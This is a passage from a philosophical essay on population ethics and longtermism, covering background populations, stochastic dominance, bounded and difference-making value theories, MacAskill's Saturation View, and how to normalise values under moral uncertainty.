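Many egalitarian theories also become additive in a large population, with extra weight for the worse off. The exception is a theory that ranks everyone from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's wellbeing by a weight that shrinks by a constant proportion at each rank. Suppose the weight falls by 10% per rank and everyone in the background population is at level 100. With at least 86 such people, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 ranks behind the whole background and so gets a tiny weight. A larger background makes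 this theory more extreme rather than more additive. As with the exponential curve, this happens because the weights shrink geometrically.

From these results Tarsney and Thomas infer that arguments from the astronomical size of the future may succeed even if value isn't a sum. They illustrate this with a present generation of 10 billion people at wellbeing 1 and a 50% risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future people at wellbeing 2. The background averages zero. Their figures imply the following reductions in risk would justify a sacrifice of 1% of the present generation's wellbeing:

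| Theory | Background population | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average view | None | 1 in 200 |
| Average view | 10¹³ | 1 in 400,000 |
| Average view | 10²⁰ | 1 in 2 billion |
| Critical-level view | Any | 1 in 2 billion |

On the average view, the size of the future hardly matters if there is no background population. With a background population of 10¹³, the catastrophe matters far more, but how much it matters depends on the size of the background, not the size of the future. The average view matches the critical-level view only when the background outnumbers the future.

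Linearity of this kind doesn't always favour expansion. If the universe is full of aliens much happier than we are, the average view counts each merely happy human as a loss, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of humans. If the background population is miserable on average, adding people whose lives are bad but slightly better than that average counts as an improvement. Tarsney and Thomas find such implications nearly as counterintuitive as the ones that lead people to reject the total view. They also point out that average utilitarians would be open to manipulation. If total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy created vast numbers of tiny animals with wellbeing near zero and sent us proof, average utilitarians here would then act much like total utilitarians.

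### How many others there are

The results require a large background population, and the only part of it we know about is on Earth. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the past 500 million years. Some people would count a mouse as much less than one person, but weighting the mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons still leaves about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population.

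A background of 5 × 10²⁰ past vertebrates makes the average view nearly linear about the future of one solar system, but not about the future of billions of galaxies. Suppose the vertebrates' average welfare is zero. If common-sense utopia lasts a billion years and each life lasts a century, it contains 10¹⁸ lives. The average view then favours giving up one utopia for a chance of 20 only if that chance is at least 5.2%, so it accepts MacAskill's gamble. For a chance of 10²² utopias, the threshold is about 0.2%, so the average view still refuses the opening gamble by a wide margin.

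That would take other civilisations. The universe is at least 150 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of that life should be beyond our influence. But nobody has found life beyond Earth, and Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this larger background than in the animals.

Even a huge animal population may not make a logarithmic theory act as a linear one. The average view depends on the number of other beings, whereas the logarithm depends on the total amount of good. If most wild animals live short lives with wellbeing close to zero, as seems plausible, 5 × 10²⁰ of them might add very little good, or a negative amount, and Ben could still be far down the steep part of his curve.

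An infinite universe raises another problem, because totals and averages may then have no definite value. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that if we can affect only finitely many beings, we might apply the additive theory to those beings. That is a natural extension of their theorem but doesn't follow from it.

One could avoid the background by counting only beings in our causal future, but then people with the same theory can work against each other. Suppose Ada and Ben each maximise average wellbeing from their own moment onwards. Ada can create either someone with wellbeing 0 who will die before Ben acts, or someone with wellbeing −1 who will still be alive when he does. Ben will then add either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ada creates the person at 0, nobody else is alive when Ben acts, so he adds the one at 6 and Ada gets an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, he adds the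 three at 5 and she gets 3.5. She therefore creates the person at −1, although both of them would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

### A multiverse as the background

A version of the argument from a 2025 online discussion is based on quantum physics. On the many-worlds, or Everett, interpretation, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. The number of happy people across all the branches is enormous, and it hardly depends on anything we do. So if value rises smoothly with that number, the small part of the curve we can affect must be almost straight. On this view, caring about the number of happy people per universe is as strange as caring about the number per acre.

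Physicists still disagree about the interpretation, but the argument would work equally well with any other large multiverse. The argument also assumes only that value is differentiable and always increasing, and the exponential curve shows that these assumptions are not enough. Participants in the discussion raised other objections.

One objection was that happy lives may not be interchangeable. Someone might care about the variety of experience within a single branch, where each newly settled galaxy is more likely to duplicate lives that already exist. The reply was that variety matters across the whole multiverse, and that it is easier to make people different from one another if they live in the same branch, so returns would if anything be more than linear. The objector still felt that distance within a branch was different from distance between branches. Losing one of two identical Earths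 in the same galaxy seemed much less sad than having a quantum coin decide whether the only Earth is destroyed.

Another objection was that our choices may affect more than a tiny part of the multiverse. If similar people in countless other branches reason as I do, then I may in effect be deciding for all of them. The defender agreed that this was the main way the argument could fail, but thought it didn't matter much, because the multiverse is so large and the correlation between very different versions of Earth so weak.

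The risk to the total also depends on what decides the gamble. If a quantum event decides it, MacAskill's 10% chance means that a tenth of the branches (by weight) get 20 utopias. The total across branches doubles with hardly any risk, much as it did when a billion Earths each made Cowen's bet independently. If the gamble depends on something that is the same in every branch, such as whether the laws of physics permit some technology, all the versions of humanity that take it win or lose together.

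Diminishing returns matter again when facts like these also determine how large the background is. Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain 10²⁰ units of good or 10²³. One project would add 1 unit in the smaller universe, and another would add 100 units in the larger one. On a linear theory, the second project is 100 times better. On the logarithmic curve, a unit is worth a thousand times more in the smaller universe, so the first project is ten times better. Ben can therefore be practically linear about ordinary gambles but far from linear about bets on what the universe is like.

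### Not knowing the background

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argued that uncertainty about the background constrains even people who don't maximise expected value. His argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates, even though the heads ticket does better when the coin lands heads. Nearly all theories of choice under risk, including Buchak's, forbid choosing a dominated option.

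Suppose you can do nothing, or take an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Considered alone, neither option dominates, because the gamble might save two lives and doing nothing is certain to avoid a loss. But someone who cares about the total value in the universe also has to add an unknown background. For any target total, the gamble raises the total from below the target to at least the target if it succeeds and the background is up to two lives short, and drops it below the target if it fails and the background is less than one life above. The first range is twice as wide as the second. So if the probability density of the background never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives, the gamble offers a better chance of reaching every target.

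This requires a spread-out distribution whose tails shrink no faster than exponentially. Tarsney thinks our uncertainty easily meets this condition, since the universe has no known upper limit on its size and its average wellbeing could be positive or negative. We need only give some credence to a distribution with such tails, because the distribution with the heaviest tails dominates a mixture far from the centre.

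His worked example uses much less uncertainty than that, with a 95% chance that the background is within 500 lives of its central value. The gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death, and he asks what chance of saving lives would make it worth taking.

| Lives saved if it succeeds | Chance needed for higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

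For the ordinary gamble, dominance is almost as demanding as expected value. For the long shot, it leaves much more room to refuse.

The dominance thresholds here are exactly those of someone with the exponential curve and k = 167 lives, which is the scale of Tarsney's distribution (its density falls by 63% for every 167 lives from the centre). In the earlier example, Carla refused an even chance of 3 units because she dislikes risk itself, and a *known* background of 1,000 units made no difference to her. If her uncertainty about the background has this shape and a scale above about 2 units, the gamble dominates and she has to accept it. MacAskill's gamble dominates once the scale exceeds about 12 utopias, and the opening gamble once it exceeds about 100,000.

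This works even against the exponential curve, which a known background never affects, because the curve has no lower limit. If the probability of ever worse universes shrinks more slowly than the curve falls, every option has an expected value of minus infinity. Someone with that curve then cannot compare options by expected value, but can still compare them by dominance. If there were a worst possible background, however, a sure extra unit would guarantee a total at least one unit above it. A gamble that might add nothing could not guarantee that, so it would not dominate the sure unit, and someone with the exponential curve could go on refusing it.

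A gamble can't dominate saving one life for certain, however large its prize, if its chance of success is much below one divided by the scale of the uncertainty, measured in lives. If the scale is a billion lives, the cutoff is about one in a billion. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of creating 10⁵² lives is worth 10²² lives in expectation, but it wouldn't dominate saving one person. Tarsney proposes that any option that nothing dominates is rationally permissible, so on his view you may choose either.

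This gives only limited protection against fanaticism, because the cutoff falls as the uncertainty grows. A billion lives is a cautious figure for someone unsure how many inhabited galaxies exist, and with a realistic figure we might have to accept gambles at far longer odds. Tarsney accepts this, and says we would then have discovered a better argument for those gambles than we knew of.

The more doubtful assumption is that the background value is independent of the value the gamble would produce. Someone unsure whether digital minds can be conscious is unsure how valuable a galaxy full of them would be, and also how valuable any digital minds built by aliens are. These two values would then rise or fall together, and the theorem would no longer show that the gamble dominates.

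## Theories on which a modest future is nearly as good as a vast one

Many people would rather have one common-sense utopia for certain than MacAskill's 10% chance of 20 such utopias, and their choice wouldn't depend on how many aliens exist. A theory that supports this choice must set an upper limit on value that we can nearly reach within one solar system. The limit usually has to apply to the value humanity adds to the universe, not to the universe's total value.

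Moorhouse and MacAskill looked for plausible theories on which a modest future is nearly as good as a vast one. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, and near-best if it has at least 90%. A theory is easygoing if many of the futures we might reach are mostly great, and fussy if very few are. Linear theories are fussy because a civilisation that leaves most galaxies empty misses most of the value.

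### A low ceiling on what humanity adds

Suppose value follows the bounded curve v = 1 − e^(−x/k), where x is the number of utopias that humanity creates. Common-sense utopia is mostly great if k is below about 1.44, and near-best if k is below about 0.43. If k is above about 12, the bound is too high to justify refusing MacAskill's gamble.

One drawback of a low ceiling on value is that it can justify enormous sacrifices to avoid extinction. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and common-sense utopia scores 0.9, so that a second utopia adds only 0.09 and a third 0.009. Suppose also that humanity has settled 10²² stars and faces an 11% risk of extinction, which it can remove only by letting the societies around every star but one die out. That sacrifice would raise expected value from 0.89 to 0.9, so on this theory humanity should make it.

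The ceiling also has to apply to the right quantity. If it applies to the whole universe, a large background population makes most bounded curves almost straight over the range that humanity can affect. (The exponential curve is the exception.) An easygoing theory therefore usually takes a difference-making view:

value = v(good in the universe with humanity − good in the universe without it)

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On a difference-making view, only what we do inside our bubble matters, however many other bubbles there are. But calculating the difference we make requires an assumption about what would happen without us. If aliens would otherwise settle the same stars and live well there, the difference made by a flourishing human civilisation might be zero or even negative.

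### Choosing a worse prospect for the universe

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that people who are risk-averse about the difference they make will sometimes choose a prospect that is plainly worse for the world. The paper mostly discusses individual donors, such as one who avoids spending on extinction risk because her money would almost certainly achieve nothing, but a whole civilisation can face the same problem.

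In a version of their main case, aliens we will never meet have built 10 utopias if a coin landed heads, and none if it landed tails. Humanity doesn't know how the coin landed and can choose between two plans. The table gives the total number of utopias in the universe.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Without humanity | 10 | 0 |
| Steady plan | 20 | 10 |
| Lopsided plan | 10 | 21 |

Each plan has a 50% chance of leading to 10 utopias. Otherwise, the steady plan leads to 20 and the lopsided plan leads to 21, so the lopsided plan stochastically dominates the steady one.

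The plans compare very differently when only humanity's own contribution counts. The steady plan adds 10 utopias for certain, while the lopsided plan has an even chance of adding none or 21. On the bounded curve with k = 1, the steady plan scores almost 1 and the lopsided plan only 0.5. Raising the 21 to a billion wouldn't help, because an even chance of adding nothing limits the score to half the maximum. On the square-root curve, the lopsided plan scores higher if its good outcome adds more than 40 utopias.

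Two people who think this way can also undermine a goal they share. In another of the paper's examples, each of them can either save two lives for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of saving four or none. Each safe option also has a downside as bad as losing 0.9 of a life. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. On the square-root curve, both people choose the safe option, and together they achieve the equivalent of 2.2 lives saved. If both had gambled, they would have saved four for certain.

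Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, because a benevolent person wants the world to be better, whoever improves it. They leave open whether other moral reasons could justify these preferences. Someone might value the human project for its own sake, much as a parent values her child's success, but it's hard to call that attitude impartial.

A difference-making view might avoid the conflict by sorting the outcomes before comparing them, as the online essay *Better difference-making views* suggests. One natural way is to compare the worst total under a plan with the worst total without humanity, and the best with the best. The lopsided plan then adds 10 and 11 utopias and the steady plan adds 10 and 10, so the lopsided plan comes out ahead, as it should.

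But sorting also removes the reason for adopting the view. If we are very uncertain how much good exists elsewhere, a 10% chance of adding 20 utopias shifts the whole sorted list of totals by about two utopias, which is the gamble's average gain. The gamble then counts as roughly a sure gain of two utopias, so it beats a sure gain of one. No other repair can avoid this result, because MacAskill's gamble dominates the sure utopia once our uncertainty about this background good is wide enough and unrelated to the gamble. Anyone who refuses the gamble regardless of the background has to reject dominance.

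### Two ways of combining goods and bads

Real futures contain bad things as well as good ones, and a bounded theory has to combine them. Let g be the quantity of goods and b the quantity of bads, in units such that one bad cancels one good on a linear theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods:

separate aggregation: value = v(g) + v(−b)

joint aggregation: value = v(g − b)

Separate aggregation applies the curve to the goods and the bads individually, then combines the results. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies the curve to the difference. On a linear theory, the two methods always give the same result.

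They can disagree when the curve is not a straight line. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 goods and 1 bad to one with 5 goods and no bads. The table uses the bounded curve with k = 2 units and mirrors it for bads, so that v(−b) = −v(b).

| | 10 goods, 1 bad | 5 goods, no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | v(9) = 0.99 | v(5) = 0.92 |
| Separate | v(10) − v(1) = 0.60 | v(5) = 0.92 |

On separate aggregation, the extra five goods add little because the first five already provide most of the value that goods can add. The single bad subtracts far more because it falls on the steep part of its own curve. If k is above about 4.2 units, the curve is straight enough that the future with 10 goods is better on both methods.

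### Why separate aggregation punishes size

This effect becomes extreme in a vast civilisation. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one that fills all 10²² star systems and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. In a world with $400 trillion of wealth, that share would be about four millionths of a cent, but in this civilisation it is a whole star system's worth of bads. If one star system's worth of goods is enough for a mostly great future, then on a symmetrical theory that many bads cancel at least half of the maximum value.

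A defender of separate aggregation could try giving bads less weight, but for one bad to cancel one good in a small society, the value of goods and the disvalue of bads must start out growing at the same rate. Bads must then seriously reduce total value by the time they fill a star system, unless their disvalue levels off even faster than the value of goods.

The next table shows what happens as a civilisation grows, assuming that a millionth of it is always bad and that k is one utopia.

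| Star systems settled | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 10 million | 0.00005 | 1.00 |

With separate aggregation, the best size is about 14 star systems. Beyond that, more goods add almost nothing while the bads keep accumulating. If bads count linearly, the civilisation with a million systems scores zero and the one with 10 million scores −9, which is worse than extinction.

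Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore classify separate aggregation as fussy, since a vast future is mostly great only if it contains almost nothing bad. This is right about vast futures, but a civilisation that stays in one solar system can be mostly great even if 1% of it is bad. Whether the theory is fussy in practice depends on whether humanity is likely to expand.

### Why joint aggregation can tip

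Under joint aggregation, a future can contain many more bads and still be mostly great, because a large surplus of goods makes up for any smaller quantity of bads. The characteristic problem with this view arises when goods and bads nearly balance. If a future contains a million galaxies of goods and a million galaxies of equally weighty bads, the difference is zero, so the future is exactly as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises the difference to one utopia, which makes the future mostly great.

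Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a tiny change in the balance could matter so much. This result follows from the claims that goods can cancel bads and that one utopia has most of the value there can be, which sound reasonable separately. Very few futures would be so finely balanced, so the problem would rarely affect an actual decision, but it's still hard to believe that the last star system could matter more than everything in the million galaxies of suffering.

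Both methods have difficulty with very bad futures. Suppose there is a limit to how bad a future can be, and the world is already near it. Someone who aggregates goods and bads separately could then accept an enormous amount of further suffering in exchange for a small amount of goods. Someone who aggregates them jointly could accept a 50–50 gamble between vast further suffering and just enough goods to cancel the existing suffering. For this reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider any limit small enough to affect real choices implausible.

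If value has no floor, even a tiny chance of a vast dystopia can again make extinction better than survival. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that extinction might not be an improvement if aliens would later settle our part of space and were even more likely than we are to create a dystopia.

### The case for an easygoing theory

The only theories that remain set a low ceiling on value, apply it to the difference humanity makes, and count goods and bads together. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that an easygoing theory is unlikely to be right. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, they grant that intuition strongly favours common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future, but conclude that this intuition is mistaken.

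That conclusion can be challenged, because a theory can meet several exact conditions and still be probable. The total view, for example, is one precise theory among countless possible ones. Anyone confident that they should refuse MacAskill's gamble has some evidence for whatever theory allows them to refuse it. For the conclusion to hold, the objections to that theory would have to be worse than the objections to linear theories, which include accepting the gamble and, without further restrictions, fanaticism.

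The tipping problem may also be avoidable. A reader of the essay proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a concave function of population size, and keeping value linear when the average is negative. Adding one more utopia to the balanced future would then barely change its value, because it barely changes the average or the population size. If a bad life is as bad as a good one is good, a vast civilisation that is 1% bad would still achieve about 98% of the maximum value.

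MacAskill agreed that this avoids tipping, and said it is a version of the variable-value view. But he pointed out that it still has to measure the difference humanity makes, and would probably make near-term extinction look very good. How good depends on the chance of a vast dystopia, which nobody knows. The conflict with dominance is harder to resolve, because it follows from the same choice that makes an easygoing theory attractive.

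### The value of variety

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft MacAskill published in April from joint work with Tarsney, proposes a reason for a ceiling on value: good experiences come in a limited range of kinds, and further near-copies of the same kind add less and less.

Suppose a vast number of people in one world live excellent and very different lives, while in another world the same number of people all live exact copies of the best of those lives. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, but most theories of population favour the copies. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off person would make some people better off and nobody worse off. The two worlds would then have the same number of people at the same level of wellbeing, so if only those levels matter, the world of copies is better than the original varied world.

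MacAskill defends the value of variety partly by analogy with a single life. Given an extraordinarily long life, few people would choose to repeat their best moment endlessly, even if they could never get bored. The first creation of Michelangelo's *David* also seems more valuable than another replica. A sceptic can reply that variety is merely useful, because it helps people learn or protects us if we are wrong about what is valuable. MacAskill accepts that it has these uses but doubts that they fully explain the intuition.

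### How the Saturation View measures value

The Saturation View sorts experiences into types and places similar types close together. An experience's type includes features such as what it is about and whether it is joyful, calm or surprising, but not how good it is. MacAskill compares this landscape of types to a colour wheel lit by an array of tiny lamps.

Each good experience adds *intensity*, in proportion to its wellbeing, at its own point on the landscape and at points nearby. A concave function φ, which never exceeds 1, then converts the intensity at each point into *illumination*. Bad experiences produce a separate map in the same way. If C(s) is the most value available at point s, and I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the good and bad intensities there, then

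value = sum of C(s) × φ(I⁺(s)) − sum of C(s) × φ(I⁻(s))

Both sums run over the whole landscape. (On a continuous landscape they are integrals.)

The draft illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells represent types of strongly good or bad experience, and the centre cell represents experiences that are barely good or bad. A strong experience spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and every adjacent cell, including diagonal ones. Each cell has a maximum value of 1, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

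Suppose there are two red experiences with wellbeing 3 and 5, one purple experience with 6, and one turquoise experience with −4. Red is in one corner, purple is in the middle of a side that meets that corner, and turquoise is in another corner.

- Red's total of 8 spreads over four cells, adding 2 to each.
- Purple's 6 spreads over six cells, adding 1 to each. Four of these are the red cells, which now have 3, while the other two have 1.
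- The good illumination is 4 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/2 = 4.
- Turquoise's −4 spreads over four cells, giving each a bad intensity of 1. The bad illumination is 4 × 1/2 = 2.

The value of this world is therefore 4 − 2 = 2.

The same grid shows the advantage of variety. If 72 units of wellbeing all belong to one type in the middle of a side, six cells have an intensity of 12 and the value is 5.5. If the eight outer types have 9 units each, the value is 7.9. Adding more wellbeing of that single type can never raise the value above 6, but the value of a varied world can get arbitrarily close to 9.

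### What the Saturation View implies for gambles

The Saturation View avoids fanaticism because the total value of the landscape is limited. In the toy example, someone who already has the varied world worth 7.9 should never exchange it for a gamble that has less than an 88% chance of paying off and otherwise yields nothing, however good the prize.

It also gives a reason for stopping partway along a sequence of gambles with ever longer odds. Suppose we start from the varied world, and each step multiplies everyone's wellbeing by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999. The first three steps are improvements, but the fourth is not, because by then every cell is almost fully lit. The theory is still timid in Beckstead and Thomas's terms, since no further increase in wellbeing would justify the fourth step. But refusing that step no longer depends on an arbitrary number, at least if the landscape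 itself isn't arbitrary.

MacAskill doesn't think that value should level off this quickly. By default, he assumes that φ is almost linear until very similar experiences become extremely numerous. One function he suggests is

φ(x) = x / (1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10)

Halfway to its ceiling, this curve differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000. He also assumes that each experience covers only a tiny part of the landscape, so experiences in small populations rarely overlap. On these assumptions, the total view is approximately right in normal circumstances, much as Newton's physics is.

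The consequences for gambles depend on how many utopias it takes for value to level off. This number is roughly S if we suppose, for simplicity, that value follows this function with x equal to the number of utopias divided by S.

| S, in utopias | Break-even chance of 20 utopias | Break-even chance of 10²² utopias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 5% | 0.0001% |
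| 10²³ | 5% | 10⁻²² |

MacAskill's 10% gamble is worth taking in every row except the first. Refusing it is justified only if a hundred billion people at a time, living on or near Earth, would experience most of the kinds of good worth having. MacAskill's other assumptions count against this. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, he argues that the best futures remain a very narrow target. Even a joyful and diverse future might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives resembled human ones and it contained no alien or artificial forms of life. The Saturation View caps value, but common-sense utopia is probably far below the cap.

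This view scores the whole universe, so choosing the option with the highest expected score never conflicts with dominance, as it can on difference-making views. Distant civilisations needn't make returns to our resources linear, because their lives may be of different kinds from ours. If their lives are very like ours, though, they may already include the kinds we would add, which would make our contribution worth less.

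### Objections to the Saturation View

Elliott Thornley objected that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replied that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must also allow that a world can be better without being better for anyone. He added that replacing identical moments with varied ones can likewise make some moments in a life worse and none better, yet the life as a whole is richer. *The Reified Referent*, a later post, defends Thornley's point and argues that a pattern which perhaps nobody experiences can't have moral value of its own. The analogy with one life is also weaker than MacAskill suggests, since the person who has the worse moments also enjoys the variety, while separate people don't share one another's experiences.

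Other critics think he has drawn the landscape to get the answers he wants. For example, he assumes that barely good experiences can illuminate only a small part of it. Without this assumption, an enormous population of lives barely worth living could be better than a large population of excellent lives. A commenter on the forum version of *The Saturation View* called the assumption an ad hoc patch, and Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises him for fitting the whole landscape to his collaborators' intuitions. MacAskill is open about this in the draft, and thinks a good fit with considered moral judgements can justify the structure. He also offers some independent support, such as the suggestion that a flash of creative insight may have no barely good version.

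The number of types of experience matters just as much. In the comments on *The Saturation View: some responses*, one reader suggested that the number of distinct experiences might grow exponentially with the number of neurons, in which case no civilisation could produce more than a tiny fraction of them. If each counted separately, value would in practice be linear in resources. MacAskill's measure of similarity partly prevents this, because an experience that differs only in the shade of some background object counts almost as a copy. Copies still have value on his view, and two blissful clones are much better than one.

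Another reader raised the opposite worry, that in an infinite and sufficiently varied universe, every kind of experience already exists infinitely many times, so all of them are fully realised and nothing we do can add to that. The draft admits that we may well live in such a world, and suggests using a number system with infinitesimals, so that another happy life still counts as a tiny improvement when the ordinary scores are tied.

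The most serious objection concerns worlds already full of suffering. In the toy example, suppose that six million units of one type of suffering are spread over six cells. Doubling the suffering lowers the world's value by only 0.000003, because those cells are already almost as bad as they can be. If nothing good exists yet, adding one barely good life, with wellbeing of 0.001, raises the world's value by about 0.001. So adding both would be better than doing nothing, however much more suffering of the same type comes with the life. A commenter on the forum version pointed out that torture is no less bad for its victim because others have suffered in the same way.

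MacAskill calls the problem "cheap suffering" and regards it as the strongest argument against his view. He considers counting suffering linearly instead, which would solve the problem but bring back fanaticism. A billion galaxies of suffering for certain could then be better than near-certain paradise with a minuscule chance of some much larger quantity of suffering, even if that larger quantity consisted of lives only just worse than nothing.

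MacAskill also argues that any theory with a limit on how bad an outcome can be faces a similar problem if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. One option would add a barely good life if the universe is empty, and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If there is enough existing suffering, the trillion lives make the outcome almost no worse, so the option has a higher expected value than doing nothing. He concludes that we have to accept fanaticism, accept that adding a vast amount of suffering can matter very little, or stop maximising expected value.

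He would make the problem rarer by keeping φ almost linear for longer and setting the limit on badness extremely far away. This also helps with a reader's worry that the similar experiences of factory-farmed animals would count for less than people usually assume, since tens of billions of animals a year are very few compared with the trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies needed for saturation. He also allows that all bad experiences might belong to a single type, which would avoid the implication that varied tortures are worse than identical ones. But this would make the problem worse, because suffering of any kind would then make all other suffering count for less.

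## How to choose when unsure whether value is linear

Linear and bounded theories both have serious drawbacks, so a careful person may remain unsure which kind is right. Even if she knows how confident she is in each, that isn't enough to settle a choice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with three forms of utilitarianism. The unbounded theory sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be. The doubly bounded theory sets a limit in both directions, and the ceiling-only theory limits only how good a future can be. (Both bounded theories subtract bads from goods before applying the limit.) They value four futures as follows:

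| Future | Unbounded | Doubly bounded | Ceiling-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The 0.0001 and the −10,000 just stand for a very small number and a very large one. With 10²² stars within reach, realistic figures would be far more extreme.

Suppose she gives each theory a one-third chance of being right. The obvious method is to average each option's score across the theories and choose the option with the highest average, much as people weigh the possible weather when deciding whether to take an umbrella. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Common-sense utopia scores (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. A guarantee of it is therefore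 about as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction.

The same method can compare Moorhouse and MacAskill's safety-focused and upside-focused policies from earlier. The first has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest split equally between the best feasible future and extinction, and the second has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst feasible future, the scores are:

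| Theory | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Doubly bounded | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling-only | 0.77 | −999 |
| Average | 0.53 | −333 |

Safety wins by a huge margin, entirely because of the ceiling-only theory. An average of the other two theories would favour the upside-focused policy, by 0.6 to 0.41. But this method would still favour safety if she gave the ceiling-only theory just a 1 in 5,000 chance and split the rest equally between the other two.

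### The arbitrary unit

The averages rest on the assumption that the best feasible future is better than extinction by the same amount in all three theories. Nothing in the theories supports that assumption, because each theory's unit of value is arbitrary. Dividing every number in the ceiling-only column by 10,000 doesn't change how that theory ranks any gamble. But it changes the average scores to 0.27 for the safety-focused policy and 0.37 for the upside-focused one, so the upside-focused policy now scores higher, even though her confidence in each theory hasn't changed.

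MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, describe the same problem for someone unsure whether total or average utilitarianism is true. Suppose we treat the two theories as agreeing about how much wellbeing is worth in a world with only one person. In a world of 8 billion people, raising everyone's wellbeing by one point is then worth 8 billion on the total view and 1 on the average view. The total view would decide almost every real choice about population, even for someone who thinks it unlikely to be true. If we instead treat the theories as agreeing in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view would decide almost all of these choices.

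Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that, as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value pushes people towards acting on the total and critical-level views, even if they have little confidence in either.

### Ways to set a common scale

Normalisation means choosing a feature of the theories' values and treating it as equally large in every theory. The table applies several methods to the two policies, with one-third confidence in each theory. Scores are scaled so that the best feasible future has a value of 1 under the unbounded theory.

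| What is equal across theories | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Range, from the worst future to the best | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Variance, if the worst future has a 1% chance | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Variance, if the worst future has a 0.1% chance | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Particular values, compared two theories at a time | 0.02 | 0.17 |

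Range normalisation ignores everything between a theory's extremes, even though it looks fair. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine Sophie, who is 99% sure of a bounded utilitarianism whose limits are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and treats nearly all other acts alike. She can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. Range normalisation makes one lie as serious as the whole distance between the utilitarian limits, so under this method she shouldn't lie.

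Moorhouse and MacAskill object that the first three methods in the table depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought, so the best feasible future on the unbounded theory became correspondingly larger. If the value of that future has to stay at 1, each life must count for less than a billionth as much as before, while the bounded theories hardly change.

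Suppose someone is 99% sure of the unbounded theory and 1% sure of the doubly bounded one. She faces MacAskill's choice between one common-sense utopia for certain and a 10% chance of 20 such utopias. If humanity could only ever reach 20 star systems, the sure utopia would score 0.06 and the gamble 0.10, so she should gamble. With 10²² systems within reach, the sure utopia scores 0.008 and the gamble at most 0.001, so she should refuse. Her options are the same in both cases, yet learning that there are more stars takes away nearly all the influence of the theory she is almost certain is true, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd.

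Variance normalisation compares how widely each theory's values are spread. This requires a probability for each possible outcome, and the choice of probabilities can change the verdict. The table uses a 10% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of common-sense utopia, with the remaining 50% split between extinction and the worst future. The upside-focused policy wins if the worst future has a 1% chance, but loses if it has a 0.1% chance. A less likely worst future adds less to the spread of the ceiling-only theory, so normalising gives that theory more weight. Under Moorhouse and MacAskill's own assumptions, the safety-focused policy is narrowly better.

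MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think variance is the best of the statistical methods because it gives theories "equal say". In their argument, every theory starts out rating all options as equally good and has the same budget for moving away from this position. If we measure distance in the ordinary geometric way, the theories end up with equal variance. Other measures of distance support other methods, including range, so the argument isn't decisive. A collaborator acknowledged that their joint search for a principled method had, in a certain sense, failed (*Intertheoretic utility comparison*).

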